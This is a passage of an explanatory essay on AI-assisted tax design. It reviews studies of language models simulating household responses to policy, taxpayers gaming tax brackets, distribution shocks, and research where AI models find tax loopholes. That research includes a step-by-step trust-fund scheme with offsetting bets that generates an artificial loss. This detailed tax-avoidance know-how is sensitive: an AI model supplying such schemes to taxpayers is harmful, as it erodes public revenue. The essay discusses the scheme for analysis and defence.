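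Li and Ji used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small and now old. They also studied climate messages, which, unlike a tax, cost people nothing. In two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants, they found no consistent link between realism and accurate effects. Newer models might do better, but The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a study that gives reason for doubt. Using transcripts from about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments, the study found that training models to be helpful assistants makes them worse at imitating people, and that the effect grows with each generation.

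### Rebates, job losses and pay rises

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer language models on American household surveys. In 14 of its 32 tasks, the model predicts how a household responded to a policy or a shock, such as the tax rebates of 2001, the stimulus payments of 2008, a change in how long unemployment benefits last, or the loss of a job. The model receives the household's characteristics, its recent history and the state of the economy, and predicts what the household reported next.

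For amounts of money and other numbers, Huang and colleagues divided each model's error by the error from assuming no response at all. A score below 1 therefore beats the assumption that the policy does nothing. These are some of the scores on the policy tasks:

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (a statistical model) | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 |
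| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on survey data, average of 16 answers | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained, one answer | 1.43 |

Fable 5.1, the best language model, cut the error by 13.6 per cent. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, cut it by about 21 per cent, but the team trained it separately on data from each task, including the policy tasks. A government planning a new kind of tax has no such data. Fable 5.1 got its score without special training, so the ranking understates its usefulness for an untried policy.

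Huang and colleagues also trained small open models on the tasks that involve no policy change, and report that the improvement carried over to the policy tasks. It did for Qwen3.5-4B, but even the improved model was less accurate than assuming no response. The same training made a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, worse at predicting numerical responses to policy. As in Li and Ji's experiment, models that learned how households normally behave did not necessarily learn how they react to a policy change.

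The leading models often overestimated how strongly people would react. One question asked people what share of a permanent 10 per cent rise in income they would spend or donate. The median household said 5 per cent, while Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30 to 40 per cent.

Overestimating how much households spend from extra income could badly distort a tax design. Suppose an AI planner is asked to design a permanent tax cut that raises consumer spending by $10 billion. If its simulated households spend 35 cents of each extra dollar, it will recommend a cut of about $29 billion. If real households spend only 5 cents, spending will rise by just $1.4 billion. The planner would also overestimate how much of the lost revenue sales taxes would recover, and underestimate how much people save and therefore how much a tax on savings could raise later.

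The 5 per cent is what people said they would do, and they might act differently when the money arrived. Standard economic theory predicts that people spend most of a permanent rise in income, so the models may be closer to real behaviour than the survey suggests. Simulated people don't always spend too much, either. In the simulation of Lakeside in Nepal, agents played by a language model kept nearly all of a cash windfall, so a designer can't scale down every simulated response by the same amount.

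On questions with a few possible answers, the leading models made the opposite mistake and predicted too little change. In one task, only about half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but three leading models predicted this for 94 to 100 per cent of them. They also missed every worker who gave up looking for work. "Still unemployed" may be a sensible guess for any one worker, but if a simulation treats every guess as what happened, almost nobody in it will find a job. A planner using it might conclude that a tax credit for people who start work is pointless.

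### Evidence that the predictions can be useful

The most favourable evidence comes from experiments on persuasion and opinion. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), published in Nature, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as simulated participants and predicted each effect by comparing its answers under different conditions. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. In an earlier working paper, Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85.

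The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorised the results. In a second set of 15 very large studies that tested many interventions at once, the correlation was lower but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

These results do not contradict Li and Ji's, because a model that predicts every effect to be twice its real size will still rank the effects correctly and have a perfect correlation. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Such a model could help officials choose which five of fifty tax proposals deserve a proper study, but it would be much less reliable for deciding whether a rate should be 57 or 73 per cent.

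Those two rates differ only because the elasticity doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If the true value were 0.25 and a planner believed it was 0.5, a government that wanted only revenue would set its top rate 16 points too low. It would then collect about 7 per cent less from income above the threshold, assuming that top incomes keep their usual shape. With the opposite mistake, it would collect about 9 per cent less. These losses are fairly small because revenue changes slowly near its peak, but taxpayers would notice the difference more. Someone with $800,000 above the threshold would pay about $125,000 more at the higher rate, if their income stayed the same.

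The accuracy the simulation needs depends on what the government wants from it. If it wants a top rate within 5 percentage points of 73 per cent, the designer needs to know that the elasticity of taxable income lies between about 0.19 and 0.31. But Neisser's review of the published estimates put the average anywhere from 0.074 to 0.827.

Taxes also interact with benefits and with one another, and language models seem to be worse at reproducing interactions than single effects. *The AI interviewer* summarises two more tests. In one, a model predicted the results of 276 economics field experiments with about 78 per cent accuracy. In the other, GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a tax cut might encourage parents to work only if they keep their childcare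 benefit.

Training on experiments can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies excluded from training, their best model's answers were 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers. This mainly measures realism, so it doesn't show how much the estimated effects improved.

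### Two tests closer to taxation

*S²-MAS*, a simulation framework from a team led by the University of Hong Kong, includes a test on a real tax reform. In October 2018, China raised the monthly amount that workers can earn before income tax from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan, and changed the tax brackets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S²-MAS*, simulated how 1,060 urban households divided their money between spending and saving from September to December. They compared language models adapted to household finance with a "rational" benchmark, a program that calculates each household's best spending plan from assumed preferences:

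| Method | Average error in yearly spending (yuan) | Change in spending due to the tax cut (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| YN-master-9B (language model) | 51,312 | −904 |
| Earlier spending carried forward | 52,421 | not simulated |
| Rational benchmark | 53,128 | +250 |
| YN-Lite-4B (smaller language model) | 53,990 | +503 |

YN-master-9B predicted yearly spending best. Its error was 3.42 per cent lower than the rational benchmark's, and 2.11 per cent lower than that of assuming households would spend what they had spent before. But the tax cut gave the average household 221 yuan over the period, and the model predicted that the household would spend 904 yuan less. This tax simulation shows the problem with judging a model by how well it predicts spending levels, since the most accurate model gave the least plausible response to the reform.

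The test could hardly have exposed the mistake. A gain of 221 yuan is about 0.2 per cent of the average household's yearly spending of 99,301 yuan, and less than 0.5 per cent of the model's average error. For the first eight months of the year, every method used the household's earlier spending. YN-master-9B also underestimated average spending by 19.7 per cent, and its advantage came from the highest-income third of households, so its lower error may come more from conservative estimates for big spenders than from predicting the tax cut's effects. The team also has not established that the models' training data excluded all of these households.

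The pension study is encouraging on a narrower question. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict whether Chinese workers without a formal employer join a pension scheme and, if so, which one. They gave it each worker's finances, family circumstances and pension history, along with the local rules. They measured its predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 0.93 on workers from the same survey who were not in its training data, and averaged 0.75 on four other surveys.

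This is good evidence that a model can learn who joins under the existing rules, but it isn't evidence about what happens when the rules change. The study never compares enrolment before and after a reform, and the team leaves systematic simulation of changed policies to future work. Past enrolment is also one of the inputs, and someone who has paid in for 14 years will probably go on paying. The drop from 0.93 to 0.75 on the other surveys is another reason for caution. Those surveys covered the same country within about two years, and a new pension rule could change the situation much more than a new questionnaire does.

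### How conventional models compare

The usual alternative in a finance ministry is microsimulation software like PolicyEngine's. In its simplest form, it assumes that people don't change their behaviour. HouseholdBench uses the same assumption as its baseline, and the best language models beat it. To account for behavioural responses, economists can add an elasticity estimated from past reforms. The Lucas critique applies directly to that number, but everyone can see it, and an official can double it and check how the revenue forecast changes. A language model's assumptions about taxpayers are spread over billions of parameters, and researchers can find them only by testing the model.

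Conventional models shouldn't be trusted automatically either. When Graber and colleagues studied Norway's 2006 tax cut, their estimate of the cost of raising one more krone was about four times the figure from a conventional calculation using the same reform and tax records. Economists can disagree this much even about a reform that has already happened, so a language model that agrees with a conventional model may just share its mistakes. In the Chinese test, the rational benchmark, which comes from the same economic tradition, did slightly worse than carrying earlier spending forward.

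Neither HouseholdBench nor the Chinese test compared language models with a microsimulation model that includes an estimated elasticity. A government deciding whether to replace its existing tools should ask for that comparison.

### Predicting reforms the model has not seen

Both kinds of model would be more credible if they correctly predicted the effects of real reforms. A tester would build the model using only data from before a reform, give it the new tax rules, and use it to predict the change in hours worked, reported income or revenue. The tester would then compare the prediction with the best estimate of the reform's effect, which comes from comparing people the reform affected with similar people it did not. The model should predict better than two simple baselines, one that assumes no response and one that uses a single published elasticity. It should do so over many reforms,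 including both tax rises and tax cuts, because one success could be luck.

Language models create a special difficulty because they may have read about the reform and its results. HouseholdBench includes survey data released after 16 February 2026, later than most of the tested models' training data. The models did about as well on it as on older data, which suggests they had not memorised the answers. But news articles report the results of a famous tax reform far more often than individual survey answers. To test how knowing the results could affect a model's answers, Li, Wang and colleagues gave their models statistics on what happened after the Chinese reform. YN-master-9B changed its spending choice in 38 of 128 comparisons. Changing the year in a description of the reform from 2018 to 2031 changed none of its answers, but that can't show whether the reform was in its training data.

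The reform also has to be large enough to measure, which China's was not for the households in that test. And the tester should look at each kind of behaviour separately. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, fitted simulated residents of the United Arab Emirates to data on people's movements in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, then predicted movements from October 2021 onwards. This is the right kind of test, but it used only ten simulated people and ten dates. Averaged over six categories, the simulation's error was 20.7 per cent lower than a statistical model's. But it was worse in three of the six, and without the workplace category its average error would have been about 18 per cent higher than the statistical model's. A tax simulation could likewise do well on average and still be wrong about everyone near the bottom of the income scale. Madden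 (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, recommends reporting accuracy separately for each important group and checking whether simulated people vary as much as real ones, because simulated people's answers tend to be too similar.

Even a model with a good record can mislead a planner that compares many tax schedules. If 100 schedules would each raise $10 billion, and a simulation's estimates are typically off by $2 billion in either direction, the schedule that looks best will seem to raise about $15 billion because its revenue is the most overestimated. This error grows as the planner tries more schedules, and the AI Economist's planner has about 1.8 billion to choose from. The search may also favour schedules unlike any that a country has tried, for which past reforms provide the least evidence about how people would respond. A second simulation,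 built separately, can catch some of these errors if it evaluates only the winning schedule. Officials can also limit the planner to modest changes from existing rates, where the model's record is most relevant.

The cleanest test is to publish a forecast before a reform takes effect, because no language model can have read the results beforehand. Legislatures often pass tax changes months in advance, so a team could record the model's predictions, wait for the tax records and compare the two. The team would have to keep an exact copy of the model for several years, which is difficult with commercial models because, as Bickley points out, suppliers can change or retire them without notice. Models with downloadable weights avoid that problem, although on HouseholdBench they were mostly worse than the best commercial ones at predicting what households do.

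## Will taxpayers find ways around the design?

A simulation can predict working hours well and still be wrong about revenue, because people can also lower their taxes without working less. Tax gaming means legally shifting income between years or forms, as when a consultant delays an invoice until January or a business owner takes dividends instead of a salary. Other legal avoidance relies on the wording of the law, for instance using a trust to claim a loss the taxpayer never suffered. Tax evasion, such as a builder not reporting cash payments, is illegal.

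### Good years and bad years

Zheng and colleagues found that high earners in the AI Economist learned to game the tax system without being programmed to do so. These workers moved labour, and therefore income, between tax years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. They paid less tax than they would have if they had earned the same total evenly across the years.

A simplified schedule shows why this works. Suppose the marginal rate is 10 per cent on income up to 40 coins, 60 per cent between 40 and 160, and 10 per cent above 160. Two workers each earn 320 coins over two years:

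| | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady worker (160, then 160) | 76 | 76 | 152 |
| Uneven worker (280, then 40) | 88 | 4 | 92 |

The uneven worker has moved 120 coins of income from the second year to the first. In the second year, the tax on those coins would have been 60 per cent, or 72 coins. In the first year they come on top of an income of 160, where the rate is 10 per cent, so the tax is 12 coins. The worker saves 60 coins.

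Shifting income from a bad year to a good one saves tax whenever that income is taxed at a lower rate in the good year. This never happens if rates only rise with income. With rates of 10, 30 and 50 per cent in the same three brackets, the steady worker would pay 80 coins and the uneven worker 104. This fits the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who saw no gaming under the progressive US schedule. Under the AI's schedule, which taxed middle incomes most heavily, at least 64 per cent more yearly incomes fell in the low-rate bracket between 204 and 510 coins than under the other tax systems.

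In real tax systems, marginal rates can also fall as income rises, even when the published income tax rates only go up. For the American family with a marginal rate of 67 per cent, the rate drops by 31 points once its tax credits have phased out. A self-employed parent in that position could gain by doing two years' work in one.

Zheng and colleagues found that the AI's schedule lost more revenue as gaming increased, but still raised the most revenue of the systems they compared. The planner had trained alongside workers who gamed the tax, so its welfare score already reflected the loss. A designer may reasonably accept this loss if preventing it would cost more. But the two workers in the table earn the same and pay very different amounts of tax, possibly only because one has more control over when the money arrives.

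Gaming the tax is also easier in Gather-Trade-Build than in most jobs. The simulated workers' burden rises in direct proportion to their total labour, so a frantic year followed by an idle one is no more tiring than two ordinary years, and they have no rent to pay in the idle year. An employee on a monthly salary could hardly do the same, but a company owner could do it more easily than the simulated workers, since moving the date of a payment doesn't require moving any work.

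One remedy is to tax people on their average income over several years. Both workers in the table average 160 coins, so both would pay 152 over the two years, and the uneven worker would gain nothing. Averaging also helps people whose income varies through no choice of their own. Under the progressive schedule, averaging would cut the uneven worker's bill from 104 coins to 80.

Taxing average income over two years doesn't completely remove the incentive to shift income, because a worker could still earn a lot in one two-year period and little in the next. Longer periods make that harder, but they require the government to collect provisional payments and settle the bill years later. If an AI resets the rates every year, the law must also specify which year's rates apply to the average.

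### Income the state cannot see

Zheng and colleagues state that their workers cannot hide income, so the experiment does not test evasion. Leaving evasion out can change which tax rate looks best. Suppose a plumber can hide $10,000 of income but, given the trouble and the risk of a penalty, will do so only to save more than $4,000 in tax. At a rate of 30 per cent, hiding the money would save $3,000, so the plumber reports it and the state collects $3,000. At 60 per cent, hiding it would save $6,000, so the plumber hides it and the state collects nothing. A planner whose taxpayers always report their income would expect to collect $6,000 at the higher rate.

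*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) calls models like the AI Economist "naive simplifications of the real world" because they exclude clever non-compliance. That is a little harsh, since the AI Economist did produce tax gaming, but the criticism holds for evasion and for schemes that depend on legal wording. The simulation's tax law consists of seven brackets and a formula, so it has no legal wording to exploit.

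### Loopholes in the wording

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, compares tax law to software in *Hacking the Tax Code*. Tax law takes a year's financial information and produces a tax bill, and it has bugs, some in the drafting and some in how people interpret it. *Shelter Check*, a 2022 paper by Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, proposed using AI to search tax law for such bugs so that Congress or the Treasury could fix them before anyone exploited them.

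The same team tested language models' progress in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). They assembled 36 known American tax schemes, each of which took a tax lawyer at least nine hours to reconstruct and check. Two of the schemes use flaws in the wording of the large 2017 tax act.

In one scheme, a foreigner owns an asset that counts as having cost $100 and is now worth $20. After five steps involving trusts, an American taxpayer claims the $80 loss. The fourth step gives the American the sole power to take over the trust's property. If the foreigner holds that power instead, the scheme fails.

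The team asked whether each scheme was "viable" or "correct". A viable scheme has a reasonable basis in some legal authority, which can be enough to avoid penalties if the taxpayer discloses it. A correct scheme would also win in court. Many schemes are viable but not correct, and their users hope that nobody audits them. The team also made a broken version of each scheme by changing one step so that it could not work. These are the numbers the models judged viable, without seeing the lawyer's analysis:

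| Model | Real schemes judged viable (of 36) | Broken schemes judged viable (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 | 14 |
| Claude 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

An expert would have put zero in the last column. The models' answers tended to be that a scheme worked, and in early trials they included made-up facts that would make the broken schemes work. When the team gave the models only the law, the starting facts and the goal, OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working scheme in 11 of 36 attempts and Claude 3.5 in 7.

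One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer joins other investors in a common trust fund, which buys two opposite bets, one of which loses exactly what the other gains. Suppose the loss and the gain are $100 each and the taxpayer owns 90 per cent of the fund. The fund closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer reports $90 of the loss. The other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 20 per cent. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports only $20 of the gain. The taxpayer has a net loss of $70 to deduct, although the bets cancelled out. The others report $70 of net gain, so the treasury loses money only if they pay a lower rate on it.

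A tax expert gave this scheme the top grade because it worked under the legal texts supplied. But a court can look beyond those texts, and *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) concludes that the scheme would probably lose. The paper still calls the scheme a "wake-up call about the risks AI poses to tax revenues". The model that generated the scheme dates from September 2024.

Fratrič and colleagues translated a selection of company tax rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. They then used a program to explore ways an American company with a patent could set up subsidiaries in Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Bermuda. The subsidiaries could license the patent to one another, which moves profit between countries. All the complete structures earned the same revenue from customers, so in a well-designed tax system they should have kept about the same profit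 after tax.

When the researchers ranked the structures by profit, the profits fell in sharp steps, and each step suggested a different avoidance scheme. The most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch law. These are the basis of the "Dutch sandwich", which multinationals used for about two decades to route profits through the Netherlands to tax havens. The program had therefore found a real loophole, but it was already famous, and the researchers had chosen the rules with this scheme in mind.

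A Prolog program can check every step exactly, but someone has to translate the law into code first, and the translation may lose a loophole that depends on a disputed word. A language model can read the original text but often can't determine whether a scheme works. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) recommends using the language model to translate and the Prolog program to check. On its own, GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompts.

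By October 2026, language models were finding previously unknown flaws outside tax law. Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used them to look for German regulations that fail to cite the statute authorising them, an omission that makes the affected provisions void. One possible case is a rule that took effect on 1 August 2026 and makes certain documents on occupational diseases confidential. A missing citation is much easier to confirm than a tax scheme, which may depend on how several authorities interact. Schneier writes in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026) that this work is in its early stages but is "definitely something that's coming".

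### Governments and advisers have the same tools

A program that finds loopholes for a finance ministry can also find them for a tax adviser. The abstract of *Shelter Check* warns of a "huge, silent hit to the treasury" if big law or accounting firms use such a program first. For this reason, Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 schemes and shared the full set with researchers at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For legislators, the TUM Legal Tech Group at the Technical University of Munich is working on AI-supported drafting of German tax law.

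The adviser has an easier job than the legislature, because one good scheme is enough to make money, while the legislature has to close every gap without penalising ordinary business. The models' tendency to approve bad schemes also hurts the government's search more than the adviser's. Officials must pay experts to sort through the false alarms, but a client who doesn't expect an audit may be satisfied with a scheme that is merely viable.

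The visible commercial uses are more routine. Thomson Reuters' *Ready to Advise strategies* lists tax-planning ideas that its software offers to accountants, such as timing charitable gifts and reducing tax on digital assets. These techniques are established, and the software will probably bring them to clients who could not previously afford much advice. Some taxpayers also ask chatbots directly, with mixed results. *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* (Farris, 2026) describes accountants having to talk clients out of following tax advice that AI made up before it triggers an audit. Neither source measures how much revenue is at stake.

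Governments learn about new schemes partly through disclosure rules. *Indicator deep dive* (Michel, Villanueva and Lorenzo, 2026) explains that the United States has required promoters to report certain tax shelters since 1984, and later extended the duty to taxpayers. Several countries identify reportable schemes by warning signs, such as an adviser who demands secrecy or takes a share of the tax saved. Someone who gets a scheme from a chatbot has signed no secrecy agreement and owes no share of the tax saved, so neither sign would be present. *Shelter Check* includes a proposal to make AI-found strategies reportable, but a tax office would often struggle to prove that an AI had found one.

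### Training against simulated avoiders

A designer can include tax avoidance in the simulation so that the planner learns to respond to it. The AI Economist already does this for income shifted between years. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe earlier work by Hemberg and colleagues in which simulated evaders and audit policies adapt to each other. A more complete simulation might let workers shift income, hide it or set up companies, and include the accountant's fees they would have to pay.

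That would be a real improvement, but the planner would still encounter only the strategies that the simulation allows. Of the 50 actions a worker can take in Gather-Trade-Build, 44 are offers to buy or sell, four are moves and one builds a house. The worker could not learn to use a trust, however long it trained. Of the 36 schemes in Blair-Stanek and colleagues' collection, 21 depend on what they call legal cleverness, meaning that the taxpayer uses the text of the law to escape a tax entirely. None depends mainly on moving income from a high rate to a low one, which is how the simulated workers saved tax. These proportions don't describe avoidance in general, because the team deliberately collected schemes based on legal texts, but they show how much a simulation without legal texts leaves out.

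Training the planner against a short list of tricks could even make other tricks more attractive. If simulated taxpayers can shift income between years but can't hide it, the planner may learn to charge one high rate in every bracket. Shifting income then saves nothing, and the revenue looks secure in the simulation. But real taxpayers can hide income, and the high rate would give them more reason to do so than before.

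Officials can identify where moving income would save the most tax without predicting any particular scheme. Moving a dollar saves at most the difference between the two tax rates involved, so they can list the largest differences in a draft between years, between family members and between types of income. In the schedule with the 60 per cent band, the largest difference is 50 cents per dollar. The list won't reveal schemes that create artificial losses, which can save the full rate, so officials also need to search the legal text. That search has to cover existing law as well as the new provisions, because o1-preview built its scheme from old rules on trust funds and paired bets.

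Cheaper avoidance would also make past data less reliable. Economists' estimates of the elasticity of taxable income include avoidance, but only at the prices people paid for advice at the time. If AI advice made top incomes more elastic, the revenue-maximizing top rate would fall, unless the government closed the new loopholes quickly enough.

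## What happens when a disaster or a discovery changes the economy?

Distribution shift is a change in the world that makes it differ from the data or simulation an AI system learned from. Cheap AI advice on tax avoidance would be one example. Wars, epidemics, storms and inventions can also cause a shift, sometimes within weeks.

In TaxAI, a household can have a bad year or become a "super-star" earner, and the programmers set the odds of both. The planner trains on many such households, so its policy already allows for these shocks. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called shocks with known odds "risk" and those whose odds nobody knows "uncertainty". TaxAI doesn't include odds for an epidemic or for the invention of a machine that does the households' work.

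A disaster or discovery can change who earns what or how people respond to tax. If a recession halves the number of high earners but the rest behave as before, a planner that takes incomes as input can adjust, provided it was trained on similar mixes of incomes. But if remote work makes it easy for high earners to move abroad, the elasticity (how strongly people respond to tax) may double while incomes stay the same as last year, and the planner's inputs would not show the change. This resembles the Lucas critique, except that something other than tax policy changes people's behaviour. A trained neural network also returns a tax rate for any input, however unfamiliar, without indicating that the rate is a guess.

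### How wrong official forecasts have been

Human forecasters have the same difficulty. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, forecasts federal revenue for the US Congress. These are three of its forecasts, for budget years that end in September:

| Budget year | Date of forecast | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | January 2008 | $2.82 trillion | $2.10 trillion | −25% |
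| 2020 | January 2020 | $3.63 trillion | $3.42 trillion | −6% |
| 2021 | September 2020 | $3.26 trillion | $4.05 trillion | +24% |

The CBO assumes that current law will continue, so its forecast did not include the tax cuts that Congress passed later. Those cuts caused part of the 2009 shortfall, and the financial crisis and the recession caused most of the rest.

The 2021 error is more worrying if the plan is to fix a tax policy after a shock has arrived. By September 2020 the CBO had months of data on the pandemic, and its forecast was still wrong by almost as much as in 2008, in the opposite direction. Job losses had fallen mainly on low-paid workers, who pay little income tax, while government support, rising share prices and high profits kept revenue up. If an AI had raised tax rates that autumn to cover the expected shortfall, it would have taxed people more during a pandemic even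 though revenue was holding up.

A local disaster can destroy much of a city's tax base. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 per cent of New Orleans. Within weeks the city laid off about 3,000 employees, roughly half its workforce, because it couldn't pay them. A year later its population was about half what it had been. A planner with a fixed revenue target would have had to roughly double the tax on those who remained, which would have given everyone else a reason to stay away. Yet the state of Louisiana ended the same budget year with a surplus of about $800 million, partly because spending on rebuilding raised tax revenue. The city and the state therefore needed very different responses to the storm.

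### AI as the discovery that upsets the model

Most federal revenue in the United States depends on people having jobs. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND, estimates that about two-thirds comes from taxes on labour. Brookings, a think tank, puts the share at about three-quarters, using 2023 data. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), also from RAND, reports that 84 per cent came from individual and payroll taxes in 2024. That figure is higher partly because it includes income tax on dividends and capital gains.

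Wenger's brief estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and other highly paid workers hit hardest. These workers pay a large share of income tax, so revenue could fall by a larger percentage than hours worked.

How much revenue the government loses depends on who gets the money that firms save on wages. Suppose a worker earns $100,000, and the government takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of profits. If an AI system does the job for almost nothing and the firm keeps the saving, revenue from that job falls from $30,000 to $15,000. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on in lower prices, there is no extra profit to tax. Price and Suresh base their scenarios on this distinction and on whether displaced workers find new jobs. They find that when AI's owners can charge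 monopoly prices, corporate tax rates would need to roughly double to match the rates on labour. When AI is cheap and widely available, falling prices could reduce receipts from business too. Even if displaced workers find jobs with similar pay, they expect a shock to revenue equivalent to a recession.

In other estimates, revenue rises because AI may add income as well as replace wages. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, a Yale Budget Lab study, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, though less if the gains go mainly to owners of capital. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the annual federal deficit from roughly 6 to 2 per cent of GDP. But they calculate that effects specific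 to AI could cancel more than half of that improvement. These include a shift from wages to more lightly taxed capital income, more people on income support, and higher pension spending as people live longer. According to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*, the full improvement would reduce the deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036.

These forecasts also depend on what politicians do with the money. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that if AI added half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth and everyone's income rose in proportion, federal debt after 30 years would be lower by 39 per cent of GDP. Only 2 points of that come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, as current law and the CBO's methods imply. But Congress has usually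 kept most spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory.

Wages may also hold up. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, points out that labour's share of American income stayed mostly between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023, through enormous technological change. Displaced workers often moved into new occupations. This history is a good reason not to assume that wages will collapse, but it is weaker evidence if AI could also do the new jobs. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work. They argue that taxes on consumption could become a main source of revenue as wages shrink, but that human consumption might later become a smaller part of the economy too.

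The planner in the AI Economist could not follow that advice, because it can change only the tax rates on workers' income. If machines took over house-building and their owners were outside the simulation, a planner with a revenue target would have to raise rates on the remaining workers. In a real economy, that would make people even more expensive to employ compared with machines. The government in TaxAI can also tax wealth and spending, so it has more ways to respond, but it was not trained in an economy where they were needed.

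### Choosing a rate when the elasticity might jump

Dynan and colleagues don't attach probabilities to their scenarios because they consider assigning them exceedingly difficult. A designer who agrees with them can still compare how badly each tax rate would turn out.

Suppose a government taxes all income at a single rate t, and total income would be 100 if there were no tax. Income then depends on the elasticity e, and revenue is:

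revenue = 100 × t × (1 − t)^e

The rate that raises the most is 1 / (1 + e), which is the Saez formula with g at zero and a at 1, because the tax has no threshold. If e is 0.25, the best rate is 80 per cent. If a shock raises e to 1, perhaps because people can suddenly move their income abroad, the best rate falls to 50 per cent. The losses below compare each rate's revenue with the most the government could have raised at that elasticity:

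| Tax rate | Revenue if e = 0.25 | Loss | Revenue if e = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53.5 | 0% | 16.0 | 36% |
| 65% | 50.0 | 7% | 22.8 | 9% |
| 50% | 42.0 | 21% | 25.0 | 0% |

Economists use "regret" to mean the revenue lost by not setting the ideal tax rate. It leaves out the damage that no tax rate could have prevented. When the shock hits a government with an 80 per cent rate, revenue falls from 53.5 to 16, but even the ideal rate would have raised only 25. The designer is therefore responsible for a loss of 9, or 36 per cent of what the ideal rate would have raised.

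A designer who wants to keep the largest possible regret small would choose something close to 65 per cent. That rate loses 9 per cent at most, compared with 36 per cent for the 80 per cent rate and 21 per cent for the 50 per cent rate. (The exact answer is about 64 per cent, which loses just under 8 per cent either way.)

A 65 per cent rate protects against the shock, but in every year without one the government collects 7 per cent less than it could, possibly for decades. If it cared only about average revenue and had to choose between 80 and 65 per cent, it should keep the higher rate unless it thought the chance of the shock was above about one in three. If the chance were 10 per cent and it could choose any rate, about 78 per cent would raise the most on average. Choosing a rate to keep regret small makes most sense when nobody can defend any estimate of the odds, or when one large shortfall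 would do much more harm than several small ones.

The answer also depends on which shocks the designer lists. If the list includes a more extreme shock that raises e to 3, the rate with the smallest worst regret drops to about 45 per cent, and the government gives up more than a quarter of its revenue if no shock comes. But if the designer leaves that shock out and it comes anyway, a 65 per cent rate would lose almost three-quarters of the best attainable revenue. The designer can't use the formula to decide whether such a shock is realistic enough to include.

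### Training for shocks

A team can train the planner on many different economies. Each training run might use a different elasticity or spread of skills, or include a sudden loss of jobs. If the planner can't tell which economy it is in, it learns a compromise rate, such as the 78 per cent above when one economy in ten has an elasticity of 1. If it can observe how incomes move after a rate change, it may learn to work out the elasticity and adjust the rate. The AI Economist's workers practise under random taxes so that they can respond to unfamiliar tax schedules, but this doesn't prepare the planner for an unfamiliar economy.

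In 2021, the team behind the AI Economist used pandemic policy to test a planner's resistance to errors. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues fitted a simulation to American data on COVID-19 and the economy. In the simulation, state governments chose how strict to make their restrictions, and the federal government chose how much to pay in subsidies. The reward combined public health with economic output.

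The planners used log-linear policies, which are easier to explain than large neural networks. These policies multiply each input, such as the number of recoveries, by a weight and add up the results to decide how likely each action is. The best ones responded strongly to changes in recoveries and vaccinations, and in the simulation they achieved higher welfare than the policies governments had actually followed. The policies still did well when the team changed the simulation's parameters without retraining the planners, for instance by raising or lowering the infection rate.

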